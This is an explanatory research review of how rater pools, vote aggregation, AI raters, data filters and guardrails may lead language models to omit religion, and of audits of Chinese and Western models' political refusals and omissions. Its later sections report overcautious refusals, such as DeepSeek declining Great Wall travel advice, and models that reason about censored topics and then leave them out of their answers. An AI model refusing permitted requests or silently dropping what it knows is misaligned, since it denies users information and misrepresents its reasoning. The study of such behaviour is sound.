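The InstructGPT figures also make it risky to assume that raters were secular. Of the people who gave details, about four lived in the Philippines, which is mostly Catholic, and about four in Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what they believed, but they may well have been more religious than a similar group from London or San Francisco.

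### What a majority vote does to a minority

How a developer combines ratings can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose that 32% of raters prefer an answer that mentions religion to one that doesn't. If one rater judges each pair, the answer that mentions religion wins 32% of the time. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides, it wins about 24% of the time (3 × 0.32² × 0.68 + 0.32³).

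| How the developer combines ratings | How often the religious answer wins |
|---|---|
| One rater | 32% |
| Majority of three | 24% |
| Majority of five | 19% |
| Majority of eleven | 10% |
| Three raters, keeping only unanimous votes | 9% |

A reward model trained on these votes would overestimate how much the raters disliked religious answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins 32% of the time scores about 0.75 points below its rival, while one that wins 19% of the time scores about 1.45 points below. Five-person voting therefore nearly doubles the gap, even before training amplifies it further.

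The calculation assumes that raters vote independently and that the share who prefer the religious answer is the same for every question. But that share might be 10% for a question about a job interview and 60% for one about a funeral. On the funeral question, a three-person vote would raise the religious answer's chance of winning from 60% with one rater to about 65%. Voting strengthens whichever side is ahead on each question, so it reduces mentions of religion overall only if raters usually prefer the answer without them.

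Some of the best-known preference data was collected without voting. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list one rater per prompt for both PRISM and HH-RLHF, the data from Anthropic's harmlessness paper. Majority voting therefore can't explain any silence that a model learned from those two datasets.

Safety testing still uses majority voting. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how models handle local laws and taboos in six Asian countries and territories. Three raters who know the local language and culture judge each answer in a sample, and the majority decides the label. Choosing local raters prevents an American majority from outvoting everyone else, but minorities within a country can still be outvoted, as when two Hindu raters in India disagree with a Muslim one.

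### Do raters' backgrounds change their ratings?

The most direct test would be to record raters' religion and have religious and non-religious people score the same answers. PRISM provides little evidence of this kind because participants chose their own questions. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of participants who opened with essentially the same question. One cluster, on whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Preferences still differed within such clusters, but 14 people are too few to show whether religion was the reason.

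The evidence on culture is better. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and the countries they came from. Eight of the 1,062 candidates qualified. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, which include religious belief, to secular ones. The other runs from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing individual freedom ("self-expression").

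The first statistical model predicted a rating from how severe the rater usually was and how bad the item was. Later models added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally the rater's cultural zone. In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone improved the predictions even after allowing for demographics.

Adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences in severity between raters by only 4.6% on average across the eight datasets. The reduction was 1.1% in PRISM and 18.5% in a dataset about stereotypes in AI-generated images. Most of the variation was therefore between individuals rather than cultures.

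An average can hide strong disagreement about particular items, because a group may be stricter than others on some and more relaxed on others. Saakyan and colleagues therefore divided countries into four groups, using the two axes of the map, and looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of the items in most of the datasets they could test. One was a comment that called something about the Catholic Church disgusting and asked how many decades it would take to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries objected to it, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did.

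The 10% figure is a rough estimate. It includes any item for which such a split was more likely than not, and a stricter threshold lowers it to about 3%. Some groups also had as few as three raters. The study defines culture by country, so a devout Muslim and an atheist who both grew up in Leeds would be in the same group.

Adding more raters from religious countries might not make models mention religion more. In the dataset that included the Catholic example, the group that objected came from traditional countries in 347 of the 485 such disputed items. A harmlessness-tuned model trained on these raters' judgements might learn not to insult the Church, but it might also learn to treat the Church as a risky subject, just as reward models appear to have given lower scores to the names of groups that often appear in hateful text. Nobody in these studies tested that possibility, but it is a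 reason not to assume that religious raters will make a model's answers more religious.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, provide evidence on the other side. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should tell her worried team that she fears layoffs too. Each dilemma had two possible actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged which action was better.

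On average, different groups of raters made similar choices. Raters in England, the United States and elsewhere all favoured the more empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest difference between nationalities on any of the four traits was four percentage points, and men and women differed by no more than two. Age mattered slightly more. The youngest raters favoured empathy 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

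This result is reassuring about empathy but is weaker evidence about religion, because about 93% of the ratings came from England and the United States and the published breakdown doesn't include religion. The averages could also hide disagreements, since two groups can each choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Saakyan and colleagues also found only small average differences and saw the sharpest splits on particular items.

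### Raters can only choose from what they see

Zhang and colleagues give an example very close to the AllFaith questions, in which a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer one that says healing takes time. If the model almost never produces the first kind of reply, raters never get to choose it, and the data doesn't show that some of them prefer it.

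Suppose a model mentions religion in 8% of its answers, the average that Wingate and colleagues found in finished models. If a rater compares two independent answers to the same question, the chance that exactly one mentions religion is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%. In the other 85% of comparisons, either both answers mention religion or neither does, so the rater's choice doesn't show whether they want it mentioned.

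Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read ordinary requests to a chatbot and chose between answers that expressed different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose answers in English almost always expressed secular, self-expression values. These answers matched the preferences of only about 41% of participants. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time.

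They then tested the judging hypothesis with something close to an experiment. They took the questions and answers from PRISM and had GPT-4o, instead of human raters, choose the answer that better fitted a given set of values. In one version it always favoured traditional values, as a uniformly traditional pool of raters might. They trained two Llama models on its choices and compared them with the originals.

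Fine-tuning on the choices barely changed the models, whose new answers beat the old ones on traditional values only about as often as chance would predict. The researchers next asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, and had GPT-4o choose among those. After fine-tuning on these choices, the new answers beat the old ones roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only about 86% of secular-versus-traditional comparisons, but it used the same standard in both conditions, so the difference came from the answers it had to choose from.

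This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the judging hypothesis. Replacing every secular rater with a traditional one may change very little if the answers they rate stay the same. The evidence also makes it harder to blame secular raters for the silence, since they can't mark down religious answers they never see. Their preferences could have caused the silence only if the model mentioned religion fairly often before preference tuning began.

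The people who write the example answers may matter more than the raters, because raters can only choose from what a model has already written. That would fit the larger effect that Bhatia and colleagues found for example answers. But most published figures about annotators don't separate writers from raters.

Traditional values are also only a rough stand-in for religion. An answer can be traditional without mentioning God, for example by telling a son to obey his father. The models' lean varied by language too, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English.

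### Frequent worshippers and early models

The best-known evidence about religious groups comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability that a model gave to each option with the share of Americans who had chosen it, and repeated this for 60 demographic groups. Their measure gave partial credit for close answers, so when most people said "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" scored higher than one that answered "not at all".

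All nine models matched some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people, people aged 65 or over and people who often attended religious services. These groups overlap, since older Americans are more likely to be widowed and to attend services, so the results may partly reflect a single pattern.

Human feedback seemed to make some models less like religious Americans. Models without this training were closest to Protestants and Catholics, among other groups. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who were liberal, wealthy, well educated and either not religious or members of a smaller faith other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this resembled OpenAI's published description of InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. They suggested that frequent worshippers might also be hard to recruit through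 the usual crowdsourcing companies.

Three other details weaken that explanation. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the untuned ones, so human feedback doesn't always have this effect. The untuned models, which no rater had influenced, also matched frequent worshippers poorly. OpenAI's tuned models were liberal overall but closer to conservatives on questions about religion. Santurkar and colleagues warned against inferring who a model's raters were from its opinions, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial products.

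These nine models are now only of historical interest, but later models also lean secular in both Zhang and colleagues' study and The Economist's comparison. Neither result shows whether models still match frequent worshippers less closely than they match other believers.

### Instructions and screening

One objection to comparing raters with newsroom staff is that raters don't simply express their own tastes. A company can give them written instructions on what to reward, train them, and drop those who do the job badly. Zhang and colleagues used a training phase, attention tests and checks of raters' written explanations when collecting their preference dataset for Meta. A religious rater working under detailed rules may choose the same answers as an atheist, much as journalists say editorial policy influences their work more than their own beliefs do.

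Specific instructions probably reduce the effect of raters' personal beliefs. A rule to penalise medical misinformation leaves little room for a rater's religious views. But a rule to choose the more helpful answer doesn't settle whether a grieving widow should hear about prayer, so raters have to use their own idea of helpfulness. Instructions are likely to be weakest on subjects that nobody at the company thought about, and religion may be one of them, given how little OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance mentions it.

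In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good, then asked them to score the reasons for their choices from 1 to 100. Good writing and helpfulness both averaged about 83, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 67. So participants thought their values mattered, but less than quality. As with the journalists, these reports may miss influences that people don't notice. A secular rater, for example, might find an answer about prayer less helpful without realizing that their values affected that judgment.

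Screening raters for agreement, rather than for attention, could make a minority view disappear faster. A company that drops raters who often disagree with the rest will tend to drop people with unusual views along with the careless ones. Keeping only answers on which all raters agree has a similar effect, and in the earlier example it reduced a 32% preference to 9%.

The people who write the raters' instructions may matter more than the raters themselves, and screening tends to select raters who already think like those people. We would therefore learn less from a survey of raters' religion than from a copy of their instructions and the test they had to pass. A company could also hire a perfectly representative pool of raters and still get a narrow set of judgements from it.

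### When the rater is an AI

AI models now do much of the rating. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model compared answers using written principles, and UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues tested, consists of AI ratings. The religion of human raters matters less when they judge only a fraction of the answers, although the model that replaced them may retain their preferences.

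An AI rater may reflect minority views even less than a pool of human raters does. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, when people split about evenly over a dilemma, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. Models from different companies also agreed at least 83% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than rating it, but if they rate answers with similar consistency, a single AI rater would act like a majority vote with a very large number of voters. A preference that 32% of people share could then almost disappear from the data.

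Telling a model to imitate a more varied group of raters doesn't reliably solve this. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models, two trained for the task and two only given instructions, could predict which of the four groups of countries would judge an item unsafe. On two datasets, the models did better than a rule of always answering "unsafe", but they didn't do so consistently on the only dataset that covered all four groups. Trained models were more useful for spotting items on which cultures were likely to disagree, which developers could then send to people. Parrish and colleagues also cite research that found low agreement between AI judges and people on cultural questions, and a study of hateful memes in which models' judgements were closest to those of American raters.

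With AI feedback, one model rates every answer, much like a newspaper editor who reads every story and applies the same taste to all of them. Surveying the rest of the staff would explain very little about what the newspaper prints. But an AI rater is much easier to examine than an editor. A developer can show it thousands of pairs of answers that differ only in a sentence about prayer and count how often it prefers the answer without that sentence.

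## What do data filters and safety classifiers remove?

Long before anyone rates a model's answers, developers discard much of the text it could have learned from. They remove most of this text because it looks badly written or worthless, and much less because it looks harmful. Some filters are clearly more likely to flag text about certain groups of people. However, the most detailed audits cover gender and region, and the little evidence on religion doesn't suggest that filters are a main cause of models' silence about it.

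### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a word list. The developers of C4, a large collection of web text used to train early models such as T5, discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, includes "sex", so the filter would discard any page containing the sentence "Most churches teach that sex belongs within marriage". Few readers would object to that sentence, and Christian advice about recovering from an affair would be hard to write without the word. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

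A toxicity classifier is a small model that learns from examples labelled toxic or harmless and then scores new text. The developer sets a threshold and removes text that scores above it. In principle, a classifier can tell an insult from a discussion of insults, but it may just learn to react to certain words. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing classifier on historical texts and found it too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Psalm 27 would be a good test because it contains "fear" and, in some translations, "army".

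Quality classifiers select text similar to examples the developer already considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to recognise pages similar to Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. A newer filter, FineWeb-Edu, uses a small model that predicts how a larger model would rate a page's educational value. Developers usually combine such classifiers with crude rules about features such as a page's length or its proportion of letters to symbols.

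Many guardrails are language models fine-tuned to label a request or answer safe or unsafe and to name the type of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for instance, has 14 harm categories based on the company's usage policy. When a guardrail blocks an answer, the user normally sees a refusal or an error message, so guardrails are less likely than the other filters to cause an omission. They could still cause one if a developer used them to choose training examples, because the model would then learn only from answers that had passed.

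### What the C4 word list threw away

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first thorough study of a word list's effects. It compared C4 with a version that had gone through every step except the word list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages contained 21% of the text. They must have been unusually long, which makes sense because a single listed word was enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

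The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law, infant care and religion. The researchers also estimated which variety of English each page was written in. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

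Dodge and colleagues then looked at 22 sets of words for groups of people, including Muslims, Jews and Christians. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. When the researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". They charted the results for the three religious groups but didn't discuss them. The study therefore shows that the list removed some harmless religious pages, but not that religion lost more than other subjects.

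### How much each kind of filter removes

C4 is unusual because outsiders can examine what its filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets. They list ten models whose reports mention no filtering for harmful text, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Other reports are vague, such as Google's report on its Gemma models, which says little more than that the company used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that most models come without the code needed to reproduce their filters, though they don't count how many developers fully disclose them.

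They also tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each sample and counted how many each filter would remove. The ranges below cover four groups: Western men, Western women, and men and women who belong to minorities or have origins in formerly colonised countries.

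| Filter | Share of mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| Hatebase word list (mainly slurs) | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Shutterstock word list (the one behind C4) | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 11.2% to 17.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages shared on Reddit | 33.1% to 44.6% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed more mentions of women than of men, while the quality classifiers mostly removed more mentions of men. The quality classifiers were also not very effective at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged, and the Reddit version kept 69%. If filters do reduce coverage of a subject, the most likely cause is therefore a judgement about writing quality that has little to do with safety.

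Recent industry reports show that crude quality filters can accidentally remove a lot of useful text. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers applied a standard set of rules to web pages on science, mathematics and programming that they had already judged worth keeping. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each subject. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, found something similar at the Chinese company Meituan. The usual rules kept only 32.6% of their web pages, while a revised set kept 87.3%. One old rule rejected pages with too few letters, which can exclude pages with a lot of algebra.

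Both teams now handle technical pages separately, but neither describes a similar exemption for religion. Developers have good reason to notice missing mathematics, because it lowers their models' test scores. If a filter removed most of the web's advice on prayer, the usual tests probably wouldn't reveal it.

### The 2026 audit

The fullest comparison of filters and guardrails, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers gender and region. It tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from 102,727 English-language documents in Common Crawl. The filters were the two word lists from the earlier survey, the toxicity classifier used to build the open dataset Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guardrails came from Meta, an academic safety project and Alibaba.

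The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, according to whom they mentioned. (Cisgender people are those who are not transgender.)

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
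| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people far more often than sentences about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The other three filters show no such pattern. Hatebase flagged fewer sentences about transgender people because its slurs are mostly aimed at other groups. The paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too broad.

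Stranisci and colleagues calculated these high rates from 72,659 sentences that, by their account, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't describe ordinary text. In the earlier survey, which didn't select sentences this way, the Shutterstock list removed at most 4.2% of mentions. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe.

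Selecting sentences in this way could reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the filters together flag 1,000 of 100,000 sentences about one group and 1,000 of 20,000 about another. If the word list accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences in the first group and 49% in the second, the first group looks worse off. But the list has removed only 0.8% of all the sentences about the first group, compared with about 2.5% for the second. The audit shows that the word list and guardrails react strongly to flagged sentences that mention transgender people, but not how much more text about them filtering would remove from a training collection.

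The description of how the sentences were selected also doesn't match the published rates. If at least one filter had flagged every sentence, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For men they add up to 76.9%, so the filters' final verdicts must have left at least 23% of those sentences unflagged. Perhaps the researchers used a looser threshold to select the sentences, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

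The figures for Central America are the most extreme, and the paper doesn't report how many sentences they are based on. The sample must have included at least about 440 sentences to produce rates of both 0.2% and 0.4%, so chance is a poor explanation for a rate of 99.3%. By contrast, the seven rates for Eastern Europe could all come from a group of just 63 sentences.

Repeated text is a better explanation for the high flag rates among sentences that name a Central American country. Web archives contain huge numbers of near-copies, and Li, Zhou and colleagues found clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages built from the same template. Stranisci and colleagues describe no step for removing duplicates, and they calculate margins of error for these rates as if every sentence were independent. If a few adult websites repeated the same advertisements naming a Central American country, the sexual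 word list would flag nearly all of the sentences, the slur list would flag almost none, and the guardrails would probably flag them too. The published rates look much like that. MD-Judge's lower rate suggests that the sentences weren't all identical, but a handful of templates could still account for most of them. Nobody can settle the question without reading the sentences, so it would be unwise to conclude that safety systems are erasing Central America.

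Two linguistics students, interns on the research team, also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This is good evidence that the systems often flag text that a reader would keep, but the percentages probably overstate how often, because the researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the hardest cases. The students gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but two people who want to keep nearly everything would often agree by chance.

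Some of their choices were also debatable. They recommended keeping a sentence that advertised "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but a developer could reasonably discard it as spam. Removing a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier flagged, would be a clearer loss.

### Is religious text treated differently?

Stranisci and colleagues leave religion to future work. The closest thing to an audit of religious text comes from Meituan, where Li, Zhou and colleagues sorted their web pages into 26 broad themes and tracked how the mix changed during filtering. Their revised filtering rules left the mix almost unchanged. They then used a model to score the remaining pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed those that scored badly on any of the four. This cut the collection from 34.2 billion pages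 to 23.2 billion. Adult content, online communities and games lost more than average, while religion was "barely affected".

That is the best evidence that filters don't remove religion, but it covers only one company's unusually careful method. It also doesn't cover the last steps, in which the developers favoured pages that scored well for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning. A prayer would probably score poorly on those measures, though a catechism might score well.

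More selective filters unintentionally change the mix of subjects. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages by topic and by format, such as academic writing or comment sections. They found that two popular quality classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu, increased the share of pages about science, health, history and politics. They then trained a model on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu produces. It achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement in test scores. Much of what this filter measures as quality is therefore a page's subject and style.

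Both classifiers also favoured encyclopaedia-style articles, academic writing, tutorials, and question-and-answer forums. A filter like this might keep an article on the history of confession and drop a woman's blog post about how confession helped her forgive her husband. The training data would then contain plenty of information about religion but fewer examples of people using it to cope with trouble. That would fit the hypothesis about routine standards and the claim that models treat religion as a subject to study. But tutorials and forums contain a lot of practical advice, so the effect on religious advice could be small or even the opposite.

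The evidence on safety classifiers is less reassuring, although it concerns religious groups more than religious practice. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services and found that they too often flagged harmless speech about Muslims and Jews, partly because they relied heavily on words that name a group. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) reports that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave texts higher toxicity scores when the researchers added words such as "Juden" (German for "Jews") or "Israel". This penalises both antisemites and people who write against antisemitism. Some reward models similarly gave low scores to the names of groups.

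Developers have also used these tools to filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Google's Gemini and Gopher among the models whose developers used Perspective API. In their samples, the tool removed only about 0.1% of mentions of people, so even a strong bias against the word "Jews" might remove very little text. A similar bias in a guardrail could matter more, because users would encounter it every time they asked about Judaism, though probably as a refusal rather than an omission.

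### Does missing text lead to missing answers?

Developers can deliberately keep a model ignorant of a subject by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then checked every training document for those terms. Their strongest filter removed any document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. They trained some models from scratch on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

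On the harder of two tests, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop. They still lacked most of the hazardous knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the subject, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after training are much easier to undo. The filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Similarly, a model that had never learned about a small religion might discuss a text that a user pasted in, but it could hardly suggest that religion's practices to someone who hadn't mentioned them.

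Ordinary filters are a much weaker intervention than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to remove nearly everything on their subject and accepted losing many harmless documents to do so. A quality filter that removes religious writing at a higher rate than other writing still leaves a lot of it. Suppose religious pages make up 2% of a collection, and a filter removes 40% of them but only 30% of everything else. Religion's share falls to about 1.7%, which in a collection of billions of pages is still millions of pages. With that many left, a model seems unlikely to forget that people pray.

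A model can leave out a subject even when it can answer questions about it, as models' high scores on Bible questions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works well against precise facts that appear in few documents, but less well against general tendencies. They cite other studies in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. Suggesting a priest to someone with a troubled marriage looks more like a general tendency than a precise fact.

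Knowledge of small faiths is more vulnerable. If only a few hundred English pages describe a group's mourning customs, and many of them are badly formatted, written in an unusual dialect or hosted on an old community website, ordinary filters could remove so many that the model might be unable to describe those customs even when a user asked. Raising the subject in post-training wouldn't fix that unless developers also supplied the missing text.

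## What happens when a developer or government names topics to avoid?

Researchers who study religious omissions have to guess at the cause, because they know of no rule against mentioning religion. The Chinese government, however, requires AI companies to block some political content, so researchers who study answers about Chinese politics start with a likely cause and can examine how models respond. They have found many refusals and deflections, along with slanted and false answers, but fewer clear cases of pure omission, where everything in the answer is true but the subject is missing.

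### China's rules

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how they work. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed registration.

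These provisions ban kinds of harm and leave each company to work out which questions are dangerous. A company that guesses wrong may face a fine or closure, so it has good reason to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. A cautious company could easily end up with a model that withholds sightseeing tips, even though an official is unlikely to have banned them.

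Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, testing some models in 2023 and the others in 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

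The difference in accuracy was smaller. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some of these answers were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, when asked about internet censorship, wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

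The Great Firewall answer is the closest to an omission, but Pan and Xu don't report how common such answers were. Their accuracy measure detects only answers that miss the key facts altogether. A model could still pass if it correctly identified a dissident as a journalist who was arrested but left out what she had written.

### Did the rules cause the difference?

Chinese models might also refuse more because of their training text, their customers' preferences or their developers' resources. Pan and Xu tested these explanations by comparing each model's answers in Chinese and English, and found that the language made less difference than the model's country of origin. They also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller.

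The second test is weaker than it looks because decades of censorship have removed text about protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet, and a model trained on what remains would also do worst on the most sensitive subjects. The language comparison helps because English text about those subjects is plentiful.

ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused much less often than later Chinese models, which also suggests that regulation played a role. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Still, the study makes regulation the most likely explanation for a large part of them.

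### Hard and soft censorship

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to measure refusals and omissions separately. They call an explicit refusal "hard censorship" and the selective omission of important information "soft censorship". They use the word "censorship" loosely, since they usually can't tell whether anyone intended the refusal or omission.

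The researchers tested 14 models on 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals, which the researchers divided into three types. An error refusal is a message from the software around the model. A canned refusal is a preset text, recognisable because the same words appear in answers about many people. A generated refusal is one the model writes itself. Error and canned refusals suggest a guardrail, while generated refusals probably come from the model's training.

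The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, which is harder to explain as companies censoring for their home audience.

Google's Gemini is the main Western example of a product restriction in this study. With its default safety filters on, it refused more often than with most filters off, and it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The two sets of answers came from different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. The model that sorted the answers also seems to have mislabeled at least one as a refusal. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that there were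 two prominent people of that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

The researchers identified omissions by comparing each model's answers with those of the other models. A language model read each description and recorded whether the description credited or blamed the person in three areas: the UN's development goals, human rights, and international crimes such as genocide. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a particular credit or accusation, the researchers counted leaving it out as soft censorship. GPT-4o, for instance, omitted a widely reported crime for 9% of the 310 accused figures in one group of developed countries.

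Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had the highest omission rates overall. They also wrote shorter answers than most of the other models, and the researchers didn't adjust for length. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot, which would fit a model that had replaced refusals with silence. This is weak evidence, because the models agreed on an accusation for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so each omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Noels and colleagues describe their soft censorship results as not clear cut.

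Comparing models with one another also cannot detect an omission that most of them share, a weakness that matters for religion. If every model leaves prayer out of its marriage advice, the method records no omission. Because the panel was mostly Western, the baseline would never include a subject that Western models habitually leave out.

### What DeepSeek left out of its answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can use that reasoning as a baseline to compare with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to audit DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives censored Chinese articles, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one as a social issue in China.

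Only 12 topics were blocked outright, four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight with an empty reply. For another 72 topics, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the prompt but the answer contained none. Most of these involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Questions about science and technology, or about the environment and rural life, showed no such effect.

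The 72 cases are good evidence that DeepSeek could recognise the subject and still not discuss it, since the model had just been writing about the missing material. But some of these cases may be refusals rather than omissions. When Noels and colleagues asked an earlier DeepSeek model about Liu Xiaobo, it apologised, said it couldn't answer, and described itself as an assistant designed to be "helpful and harmless". A reply like that contains no keywords from the question, so Qiu and colleagues would have grouped it with fluent answers on other subjects.

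This may also partly explain why Pan and Xu found so many more refusals from DeepSeek. They counted short apologies as refusals, whereas Qiu and colleagues counted only error messages and blank replies as outright blocks. The two teams also asked different questions.

The comparison group was also small. None of its 20 topics, all unrelated to China, lost all their keywords, but a sample that size would show no such losses about 9% of the time even if the true rate were 11%, the same as for the sensitive topics. A separate test gives stronger evidence of a difference, because sensitive topics kept a significantly smaller share of their keywords than the others.

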